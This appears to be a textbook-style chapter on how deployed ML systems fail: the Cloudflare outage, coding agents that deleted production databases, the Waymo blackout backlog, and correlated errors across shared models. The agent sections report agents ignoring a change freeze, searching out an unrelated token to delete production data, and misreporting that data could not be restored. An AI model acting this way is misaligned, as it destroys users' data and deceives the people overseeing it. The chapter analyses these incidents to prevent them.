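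Sculley and colleagues use the term *unstable data dependency* for reliance on an input whose behaviour may change over time, for instance because another team controls it. Suppose a fraud team's model reports a 20% risk for payments whose true risk is 10%. A payments team trains a model on these scores, and it learns to halve them. When the fraud team corrects its scores to 10%, the payments model still halves them and puts the risk at 5%. The fraud team's tests show an improvement, and the payments team's tests don't reveal the new error if they use scores recorded before the correction.

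The fraud team may not know that anyone uses its scores. An *undeclared consumer* is a system that uses a model's output, often from a shared log file, without the knowledge of the people who maintain the model. Those people cannot test how a change to the model will affect a system they don't know about. Sculley and colleagues suggest restricting access to a model's outputs. For unstable inputs, they suggest keeping a frozen copy and updating it only after testing. But a frozen copy goes out of date, which is a problem when the input tracks something that changes quickly.

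They also recommend automatically checking basic facts about a model's configuration, such as how many features (input variables) it uses. All this advice comes from experience, and they give no figures for how often the problems occur. Ten years later, the number of features in one model's configuration file was a central factor in an outage that made many websites unreachable.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 18, 2025

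Cloudflare runs a network that stands between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to give each request a *bot score*, which website owners can use to turn away automated visitors. The model depends on a *feature file*, which lists the traits of a request that the model should consider. In a post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) explained how a fault in this file caused the company's worst outage since 2019.

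1. At 11:05 engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see details of some underlying tables. They applied the change gradually, one part of the database at a time.
2. The program that builds the feature file asked the database for a list of columns but did not specify which set of tables it meant. The updated parts of the database now listed the columns of the underlying tables too, so features appeared more than once.
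3. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software that read the file had reserved memory for at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit.
4. Cloudflare's systems sent the file to every machine in the network, as they did with each new version.
5. On those machines the file crashed the proxy, the program that passes traffic between visitors and websites, because its code did not handle the error. By 11:28 visitors to customers' sites were getting error pages.

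Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120. The number of features must have more than tripled to pass the limit of 200, which had seemed to leave plenty of room. Cloudflare does not give the final count in its post-mortem.

The engineers took a long time to find the cause, partly because the fault came and went. A new feature file appeared every five minutes, and it was bad only if the query had run on an updated part of the database. The whole network recovered when a good file arrived and failed again with the next bad one. If the update had reached half of the database and each query ran on a random part, each failure would have lasted ten minutes on average. Gradual release, normally a precaution, made this fault intermittent without limiting its reach, because one updated part of the database could supply a bad file to every machine.

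Internal errors rarely clear up by themselves, and there had recently been a series of very large attacks elsewhere on the internet, so the engineers suspected an attack. Then Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely outside its network, went down as well. Some of the team thought that an attacker was targeting both the page and the network, but the timing was a coincidence. Eventually the update reached the whole database, every new file was bad, and the failures became constant. At 14:24 the engineers stopped the production of new files, and by 14:30 they had sent out an older, correct one. Most traffic then recovered. Outside measurements fit this account. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services, recorded server errors when the bot-detection service tried to evaluate requests, but no sign of broken network connections.

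Cloudflare was moving customers from an older proxy to a newer one at the time, and the same file affected the two differently. The newer proxy returned error pages. The older one kept passing traffic but gave every request a bot score of zero, which marks a visitor as a likely bot. Customers with rules to block bots turned away many real people, while customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. An error page is easy to notice, but the owner of a site that was silently blocking people might have seen only a drop in visitors.

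The fault also reached services that had little to do with bot scores. Customers log in to Cloudflare's control panel through Turnstile, a Cloudflare tool that checks whether a visitor is human. Turnstile had failed too, so anyone without an open session was locked out of settings that might have helped them work around the outage. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts slowed the control panel, which led to automatic and manual retries that slowed it further. This disrupted logins from 14:40 until 15:30, when engineers added capacity.

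### What the model contributed

The immediate causes of the outage were a careless query and code that crashed on an unexpected file, not bad predictions by the model. Either could occur in software with no machine learning. Cloudflare's follow-up, *Code Orange* (2026), names two design changes that would probably have spared its customers. The program that read the file could have fallen back on valid defaults, and the proxy could have let requests through when bot detection failed.

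Machine learning made the error more dangerous in two ways. First, bots change their tactics quickly, so Cloudflare refreshed the feature file every few minutes and sent it everywhere at once. By contrast, it released new software first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, and reversed the release automatically if something went wrong. Second, the model sat in the path of live traffic, so a service meant to add information to each request could stop the request.

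A second outage suggests that how fast the update spread mattered more than whether a model was involved. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare changed a setting in a security tool to protect customers from a newly discovered software flaw. The change reached the whole network within seconds, and 28% of the applications behind it failed for about 25 minutes. In both cases the company was hurrying to keep up with attackers.

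A useful test before the November outage would have had to include the database, the program that built the file and the proxy that read it. Further tests of the model's accuracy would not have prevented the outage, because the proxy would still have crashed even if the model had scored every recorded request correctly at 11:04.

### What changes when an AI agent leaves the sandbox

An AI *agent* uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through software tools. Coding agents write programs, run commands and change databases. Developers usually test them in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of a computer system where mistakes cannot affect anyone else. *Production* is the live system that customers use.

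| | Typical sandbox | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Only the files and tools for the task | Often passwords or access tokens for live databases and cloud services |
| Persistent state | A fresh copy for every task | Every change remains, along with old files, forgotten tokens and outdated records |
| Irreversible actions | A deletion costs nothing, because the next task starts from a new copy | A deletion may destroy the only copy |
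| Other users | None | Customers and colleagues rely on the same data while the agent works |

In a sandbox, a wrong deletion counts as one failed task, the same as a program that does not run. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes something important in one task out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing this. A company that gives the agent 100,000 tasks should expect about ten such deletions, and the damage from each will depend on what the agent can reach and what backups exist. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 publicly reported events, treats agent failures as failures of a whole system, in which a model's behaviour combines with its credentials, its tools and the authority people have given it.

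### Coding agents that damaged live systems

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025), drawing on his posts, reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. He did restore it, and later said he should have challenged the claim.

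Lemkin's company, SaaStr, said the biggest problem was that the agent had direct access to the production database while it was still developing the application. The agent had been told not to make changes during the freeze, but it was still able to make them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, agreed that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He also said that backups existed and that users could restore them with one click, NDTV reported. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to a development database and the published application to a separate one, which protects the live data even if an agent ignores its instructions.

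Amazon disputes that AI was to blame for a similar event in its cloud business. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let an agent called Kiro fix a problem the previous December. Kiro's fix was to "delete and recreate the environment", and a tool that shows customers their cloud costs was down for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that the agent had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and that the engineers had not sought the usual approval from a second person.

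Amazon called this user error, caused by misconfigured access controls. It said that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer had contacted the company about it, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same result. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. The newspaper's sources also described a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon said that this one had not affected a customer-facing cloud service, and later called the claim that it had affected its cloud business entirely false.

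The two accounts of the December event conflict less than the dispute suggests. Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything, and both accounts mention excessive permissions. Tighter permissions could have prevented the damage whether a person or the agent gave the command. But the agent's choice may still have mattered, because an engineer with the same access might have repaired the environment without deleting it. Settling the question would require comparing how often people and agents make such choices on similar tasks. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but neither account includes such a comparison. After the event, Amazon began requiring a second person's review for access to production.

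An agent can also do damage through a person who trusts it. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site within a week in March 2026. An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting for which the document was written. Amazon replied that only one recent incident involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. The wiki was an unstable data dependency of the kind Sculley and colleagues described, because the tool's advice depended on pages that nobody had kept up to date.

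The clearest chain of dependencies is in the case of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, describes the April 2026 incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A coding agent from Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system. When its credentials did not match, it searched for others and found an access token in an unrelated file. The company had created the token to manage web addresses, unaware that it also gave permission to delete data. The agent used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, assuming this would affect only the staging copy. The deletion took nine seconds and destroyed the production database.

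The backups that PocketOS could see were on the same volume and disappeared with it. None of the affected rental firms had chosen to use an AI agent, but on Saturday morning customers arrived at offices that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of the incident. The agent's request carried a valid token, so Railway's programming interface carried out the request, as it would have for a deployment script. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface deleted it at once. Crane complained that customers could not limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens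 existed but conceded that the website did not make the choice obvious. Railway recovered the data from separate disaster backups it kept off site. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface and to backups.

Abdelwahab argues that agents are riskier users than people because they have a poorer sense of what a command will affect and tend to keep going after a mistake. This fits what happened, but he offers no comparison with human users, and Railway has an obvious interest in the explanation. The agent's written "confession" that it had guessed instead of checking is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible account of a past action without reliable access to what led to it.

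*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares the Replit and PocketOS cases with one at DataTalks.Club in February 2026. There, an agent relied on an outdated record of the site's infrastructure and deleted the production database along with its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff recovered the data a day later from an internal copy. In all three cases the agent's instructions failed to stop it, and the data survived because another copy or recovery system happened to be beyond its reach. But Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported in July that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had mistaken a production database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data.

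These stories cannot show how often agents cause such damage, because harmless mistakes and routine successes rarely become news. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise found no controlled comparison of the main ways to contain agents, only incident reports and accounts from individual organisations.

### Whether such accidents are unavoidable

*High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow on Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". He argued that such accidents are inevitable partly because complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of management. In a complex system, parts interact in unexpected ways, so the people on the spot need freedom to improvise. Tight coupling makes a fault spread too quickly for anyone to improvise, so everyone has to follow a plan made in advance. Giving the centre more authority leaves less for the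 people on the spot, so an organisation that prepares well for one problem will be badly prepared for the other.

Researchers at Berkeley replied that some organisations manage both. La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, drew on field research in US air traffic control, on the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and at a Californian electricity company with a nuclear plant. All three ran hazardous, complex and tightly coupled technology with far fewer failures than theory predicted. These became known as *high-reliability organisations*. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* explains that they escape Perrow's dilemma by giving operators a great deal of freedom and relying on a strong shared culture to keep their decisions consistent.

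Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, looked for the habits behind this record and called them "collective mindfulness". Staff treat small failures as warnings, distrust simple explanations, watch current operations closely, practise improvising, and let the person who knows most decide in an emergency. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that in high-risk uses an AI system and the people around it must together work as a high-reliability organization.

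According to Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009), Perrow countered that these accidents come from the system's own characteristics and will happen whether or not an organisation follows high-reliability practices.

A good safety record does little to settle whether accidents are inevitable, because an inevitable accident may still be decades away. A plant with a 1% chance of a serious accident each year has an 82% chance of getting through 20 years without one, but a 63% chance of at least one in a century. Good practice could therefore make accidents rare, as the Berkeley researchers argue, without ever ruling them out, which is Perrow's point.

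Both theories also apply more narrowly than people often assume. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that Perrow himself distinguished normal accidents from avoidable disasters caused by serious mismanagement. Bourrier (2011) points out that Perrow's theory fits very few accidents, and that the original high-reliability research studied only organisations under a strict demand never to fail.

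The Cloudflare outage fits Perrow's theory fairly well. The imprecise query and the memory limit had done no harm until an apparently unrelated permission change brought them together. The symptoms misled the engineers, and the bad file reached the whole network before anyone could step in. But engineers already knew methods that could have prevented the outage. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues had recommended checking the number of features, and Cloudflare already released its own software in stages.

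Cloudflare's later experience gives some support to each side. Less than three weeks after the first outage, another instant change brought down part of the network, before the company had fixed the weakness shared by both outages. Cloudflare then adopted several habits that high-reliability researchers would recognise. In April 2026, for example, more than 200 employees rehearsed emergency procedures, because the company had found during the outages that its own security systems kept engineers from the tools they needed. It will take years to tell how much these habits have reduced the risk.

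By Perrow's distinction, the Replit and Kiro cases look less like normal accidents and more like avoidable failures of management. In each case, as reported, an agent with too much access took one destructive action that directly caused the damage, without any obscure interaction. Separate databases or a second approval would probably have prevented it.

PocketOS is harder to classify. Crane did not know what the token could do, and Railway had no reason to know it was in a file where an agent might find it. The loss depended on both gaps in knowledge, the instant deletion and the location of the backups. Each had a simple remedy, but nobody was in a position to see all four together. The Berkeley group studied large organisations with trained staff and a mandate to avoid failure. A small company that combines one supplier's agent with another supplier's servers has few of those advantages,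 so it can take little reassurance from the Berkeley findings.

Some organisations also lose their safeguards gradually. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had switched off their agents' requests for approval because the requests slowed them down. Two of the agents later deleted tables from production systems. The developers had created the tables as scratch space, so no important data was lost, and the organisation did not treat the deletions as security incidents. A high-reliability organisation would have taken them as a warning, since an agent on a different task could have deleted something that mattered. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* uses this kind of gradual decline to reconcile the two theories. Good practices hold off accidents while people keep them up, but once they lapse, an unlikely event can trigger the accident that Perrow predicted.

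Loosening the coupling helps on either theory. Railway's 48-hour delay gives someone time to notice a mistake, though it doesn't improve the agents' judgment. Delays are a disadvantage when the system has to keep up with an opponent, which is why Cloudflare had sent out its feature files instantly. After reviewing both outages, the company concluded that changing its whole network almost instantly was often useful but rarely necessary. If a new file is unreadable, its machines now keep using the previous one, so bot detection runs for a while on slightly older information.

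## Many copies of one system and the shared backup behind them

One bad file disrupted Cloudflare's whole network because every machine received it at about the same time. This was a *correlated failure*, in which one shared cause makes many copies or components fail at the same time. A fleet of driverless taxis can fail in the same way because every car runs the same software. The cars also share a *fallback*, the person, procedure or system that takes over when an AI system stops or is unsure. For a robotaxi, this is usually a remote worker who answers the car's requests for help. A small group of workers can serve thousands of cars as long as only a few need help at once.

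Testing one self-driving car does not show what happens when many ask for help at once. Suppose engineers send a car to a junction where the traffic lights are off. It stops, asks a remote worker to confirm that it can cross, gets an answer within seconds and drives on. The engineers could repeat this test 1,000 times without a failure, because the worker is free each time.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025

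On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune reported that Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had hundreds of cars there. Videos showed some of them stopped in the middle of junctions while other drivers swerved around them.

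Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days later, gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Occasionally a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than the workers could answer them. Some cars waited in the road for a reply and added to the congestion.

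*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials at a city hearing on March 2, 2026, cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Other accounts counted these stoppages as cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, refer to more than 1,500 robotaxis. But one car can stop several times in an evening, and 1,500 cars would be more than the "hundreds" Waymo was reported to have in the city. The number of cars that stopped is unknown. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that Waymo refused to give it to a state regulator in January, citing trade secrets.

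Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars, and that first responders twice had to move a car themselves. SFCTA reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had started the blackout.

A city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's phone line for first responders. Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests from its cars, so the city's way of reporting a stuck car failed for the same reason that the cars were stuck. Waymo suspended its service that evening, told the cars to pull over and park, and resumed on Sunday afternoon.

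### How the queue grows

Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, KQED reported in March. The company has not published how many requests arrived during the blackout or how long each one took, so the figures in this example are assumed. If 70 operators each spend 30 seconds on a request, together they clear 140 a minute. When requests arrive at a higher rate $\lambda$ per minute, the backlog after $t$ minutes and the wait for a new request are

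$$B=(\lambda-140)\,t,\qquad \text{wait}=\frac{B}{140}.$$

| Requests per minute | Backlog after 30 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | none | almost none |
| 150 | 300 | 2.1 minutes |
| 180 | 1,200 | 8.6 minutes |
| 240 | 3,000 | 21.4 minutes |

On an ordinary day with 60 requests a minute, more than half of the operators' time is free. If the cars run into trouble independently, the number of requests in a given minute typically varies by only about 8 either way, since the standard deviation is $\sqrt{60}\approx7.7$. A surge past 140 would be more than ten standard deviations above the average, so 70 operators would be enough. But a blackout makes every car in the area more likely to need help at the same time, so the requests are no longer independent, and a larger fleet produces a larger surge.

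A shared trigger can also make each request take longer. If operators need 45 seconds to assess a crowded junction, they can clear only 93 requests a minute. If 120 requests arrive each minute, they would fall 800 behind in half an hour. They could easily handle that rate if each request took 30 seconds.

So far, the example ignores the effect of waiting cars on other cars. Suppose every 100 waiting cars block enough others to cause 5 extra requests a minute. This feedback loop is amplifying because a longer queue produces more requests. With 180 other requests a minute, the backlog after half an hour is about 2,800 instead of 1,200.

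If the power then returns and other requests fall back to 60 a minute, the blocked cars still produce about 139 a minute. The total of 199 is more than the operators can clear, so the queue keeps growing even with the power back on. The queue would clear by itself only if the power returned before the backlog passed 1,600, which takes about 22 minutes. After that, someone has to take cars off the road or add operators.

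The real backlog must have been much smaller, because a queue of 1,200 would need about 1,200 waiting cars, probably more than Waymo had in the city. But fewer requests could have the same effect if fewer operators were on duty or each answer took longer.

### Who or what was at fault

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. In the queue example, suspending the service would help most in the first 22 minutes. Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when blocked roads could lead to deaths.

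Before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered several possibilities in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The blackout might have cut the cars' wireless connections, or the cars might have rejected the operators' suggestions. Waymo might also have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests once they exceeded its capacity, which could cause "spiraling delays" even longer than the shortage of operators would suggest. Waymo later described a backlog, which best fits this last possibility, but did not say how well it managed the queue.

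Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear them, an operator may have to move one particular car before the rest can go. That is difficult if the software and the operators treat each car separately. If operators answer requests in order of arrival, they could spend the first few minutes on cars that are still blocked.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they worked well in smaller outages. This is plausible, since a small fleet sends far fewer requests under the same rule. The company has since begun telling its cars when there is a regional outage. At the hearing, its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that cars with this information would not need to contact remote assistance at a dark signal.

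The change removes most of the demand that a blackout places on operators, which is probably more effective than hiring extra operators for a rare event. But it also removes a check, so if there is a flaw in how the cars handle dark junctions that operators used to catch, every car in the outage will have that flaw and nobody will correct it.

Beyond the update for blackouts, the city's emergency and fire departments recommended connecting their "avoid the area" notices to Waymo's software, so that cars would stay away from emergency scenes. Officials also asked for much faster responses and said first responders should not have to move stuck cars. Waymo agreed on the last point and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it would not commit to connecting the notices or say how many people it had added. Since July 1, 2026, state law has required operators of driverless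 cars to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

### The Fourth of July and the November recalls

Three days later, Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco again. More than 100,000 people had come to watch the Fourth of July fireworks, and the Golden Gate Bridge was closed. Dozens of the cars were stranded in the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of battery and had to wait for tow trucks.

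The traffic lights were working this time, so information about power outages would not have helped. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service, and Koopman pointed out that a car without a connection cannot get remote help. He said that even if the cars were connected, a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 of them at once. Neither Waymo nor the city has published data showing whether lost connections or overloaded assistants were to blame.

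The gridlock also had causes other than the stalled cars. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, who called the cars one part of a "stew of bad things". Uber, a competitor, blamed Waymo for obstructing key roads. Uber's own data show that 66% of its human drivers in the Presidio were also moving at 10 miles per hour or less at 9 pm.

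Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for tougher rules in a letter described in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). He cited reports that the manual overrides meant for public safety workers had not worked as designed, and asked for working overrides, more openness before and after major events, and proof that driverless systems can handle large incidents. Lurie's phrase for this was "prove it before you deploy it" (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). Waymo replied that its cars had already served the Super Bowl and World Cup matches successfully. That is evidence that a crowd alone does not stop the fleet, but it is weak evidence of how the fleet would handle a crowd combined with closed roads, lost phone service and hours of waiting.

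In November 2026 Waymo issued a recall over junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car had followed an officer's directions, then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that such situations are hard because driving is partly social, and an officer's gestures can override the ordinary rules. These situations are also likely to affect many cars at once. During the December blackout, for example, police had to direct traffic at junctions across the city.

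Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 cars. A flaw in shared software is present in every car, whereas a human driver's misreading of an officer's signal involves only that driver. Sharing software also makes the flaw easier to repair. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall. Carmakers that need owners to bring their cars to a garage can take far longer.

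A shared repair can also fail in every car that receives it. Claims Journal reports that US regulators are investigating whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the update. Waymo's other November recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Its cars entered them in eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and in three more on November 9. Nobody was hurt. By the end of the month, Waymo had taken all its cars off freeways and still had no software fix.

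### Why a good crash record does not settle the question

Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Rivers reports the company's figure as 95% fewer. For San Francisco alone, KQED reports Waymo's figure as 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

This is strong evidence of safety on ordinary days, and the blackout does not contradict it. A crash rate is the number of crashes per mile driven. A stopped car adds no miles and rarely causes a crash, so even 1,600 stoppages would barely change the rate. The rate also leaves out harm to people who were not in a crash, such as a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind a robotaxi.

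An average per mile also doesn't show when stoppages happen. Remote operators could handle 1,600 stoppages one at a time if they were spread evenly over a year, at four or five a day, but the same number in one evening can block streets and keep an emergency dispatcher on hold.

A passenger deciding whether to take a Waymo home on a normal evening can reasonably rely on the crash rate, but a city preparing for an earthquake needs to know how many cars could stop together and how quickly the company could move them. The city couldn't learn this from more safe miles on ordinary days or from a better score on a driving benchmark that tests one car at a time.

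If a company doubles its fleet, the crash rate per mile can stay the same, but the fallback has to handle twice as many requests in an emergency. Waymo's fleet grew by about 50%, from about 3,000 cars in March to 4,488 in November. In the simple version of the queue example, the same growth would raise the rate during a blackout from 180 requests a minute to 270. With the same 70 operators, the wait after half an hour would rise from 8.6 minutes to almost 28.

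### Shared models across organisations

Separate organisations that use the same AI model can have correlated failures. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) gives the example of several insurers whose shared model misrepresents one type of building, which would lead them all to misjudge the risk. Buying from different vendors would not help if those vendors built their products on the same model. However, all the insurers would benefit when the model's developer fixed the error.

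The best evidence from real use comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4 million applications made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used software from one vendor, pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten.

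On average, the software rejected 41.8% of applications. If every decision were independent and every applicant had the same chance, only $0.418^{10}$, or about 0.02%, of applicants would be rejected ten times in a row. This baseline ignores that some positions are harder to get and some applicants are less suitable. But Bommasani and colleagues also found that the share of people rejected everywhere fell more slowly with each extra application than chance would predict. An earlier study sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a pattern that closely matched independent decisions.

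The vendor usually trained a separate model for each position, although 42 models served more than one company. It shared applicants' data more widely, because twelve games were the same for every position and it reused a person's results for applications over the next 330 days. Poor results from one round of games could therefore count against someone at many employers. The study did not measure how well the games predict job performance, so it cannot show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

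Using different models instead of copies of one may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

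*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how one defines independence and on which models and questions one includes. Suppose models that err choose one tempting wrong answer 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time. Two models that err independently would then give the same wrong answer about 54% of the time, since $0.7^2+0.15^2+0.15^2=0.535$. Part of the 60% agreement may therefore come from misleading questions.

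The same problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, but the paper measured error as the difference between the forecast and what happened. If two models both give an event a 70% chance, both are 30 points too low when it happens and 70 points too high when it doesn't. Their errors match perfectly even if 70% was the right forecast, so the high correlations exaggerate how far the models share mistakes.

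If an organisation uses a second model to check the first, how often the two share an error matters more than why. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested pairs of AI agents on the same tasks. In 90% of the 2,418 cases where at least one agent failed, both did. The pattern also appeared when the agents worked separately, so it can't be explained only by one agent passing its mistakes to the other. Pairing models from different vendors weakened the link, but even in the arrangement where it was weakest, the odds that one agent failed were about 18 times higher when the other had failed. Some tasks were probably hard for any model, but a backup is of little use on those tasks if it fails on them too.

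Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a varied set, about 20% got none. Good screening would account for some of this increase, because all the firms were filling the same job and some applicants suited it poorly.

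Better models may increase the number of people whom every firm rejects. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that 17.3% of applicants were rejected by every firm under models trained to be assistants, compared with 5.6% under base models, which haven't had that training. One stage of the training did the most to improve selection by skills and experience, but it also increased age bias. If every firm gets better at finding the same strongest candidates, each firm gains, but more of the other candidates get no offers.

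A backup model helps more when the first model is unavailable than when it is wrong, because both models may make similar mistakes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that three companies supply 80% of the market for these models, but says most application developers keep a backup with another provider. Many customers may then rely on the same providers as backups. Suppose three providers each handle a third of all requests and have 20% spare capacity. If one goes down and its customers divide evenly between the other two, each receives 50% more requests than usual and is overloaded. A customer who had tested the switch alone, when demand was low, would have found that it worked.

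## When other people and machines adapt, and small trials mislead

A new system may work well only while few people use it, like a backup provider with little spare capacity. Once everyone has it, it may stop helping or do harm.

Developers often measure a system's benefit with a randomised trial. They give the system to a few people chosen at random and compare them with the rest, who don't get it. Random choice makes the two groups alike in other respects, so the trial gives a sound estimate of what the system does for a few users. That estimate predicts the effect of full deployment only if one person's use doesn't change other people's results. *Interference* is the effect that treating some units in an experiment, such as people or shops, has on the outcomes of others.

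### A shortcut that works for ten drivers

Suppose 1,000 drivers go to work each morning on a main road that takes 20 minutes however many cars are on it. A side road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars, but nobody knows about it. A company tests a navigation app by guiding 10 randomly chosen drivers to the side road. Their trip takes 10.2 minutes, saving each of them 9.8 minutes. The company then releases the app to all 1,000 drivers, and it guides them all to the side road. That road now takes 30 minutes, so every driver takes 10 minutes longer to get to work than before the app existed.

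| Drivers guided to the side road | Time on the side road | Saving per guided driver | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.2 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 98 minutes |
| 250 | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 1,250 minutes |
| 500 | 20 minutes | none | none |
| 1,000 | 30 minutes | −10 minutes | −10,000 minutes |

Let $T_1(p)$ be the average trip time of guided drivers when the app guides a share $p$ of all drivers, and $T_0(p)$ the average for the rest. The trial measures

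$$T_0(p)-T_1(p)=20-(10+20p)=10-20p,$$

which is 9.8 when $p=0.01$. The company needed to know $T_0(0)-T_1(1)$, the difference between a city without the app and a city where everyone uses it, and that is $20-30=-10$.

Interference can also make a trial understate a benefit. Suppose the main road gets one minute faster for every 100 cars that leave it. If the app guides 250 drivers, their trip takes 15 minutes and everyone else's takes 17.5. The trial shows a saving of 2.5 minutes, the difference between the two groups. But guided drivers save 5 minutes compared with before, and the others save 2.5 without the app.

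In a real city, the size of the effect depends on how much spare room the side roads have and how many drivers follow the app's advice, and a trial with very few drivers doesn't measure either one.

### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

Job applicants affect each other's chances because they compete for the same places. Suppose an employer interviews the five applicants with the best cover letters out of 50. An applicant who rewrites a mediocre letter with AI may get an interview that someone else would have had. If all 50 applicants rewrite their letters with AI, the employer still interviews only five. The employer may also find it harder to tell from the letters who would do the job well.

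*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measures how much information cover letters carried on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added a button that writes a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile. Employers cannot see who used it.

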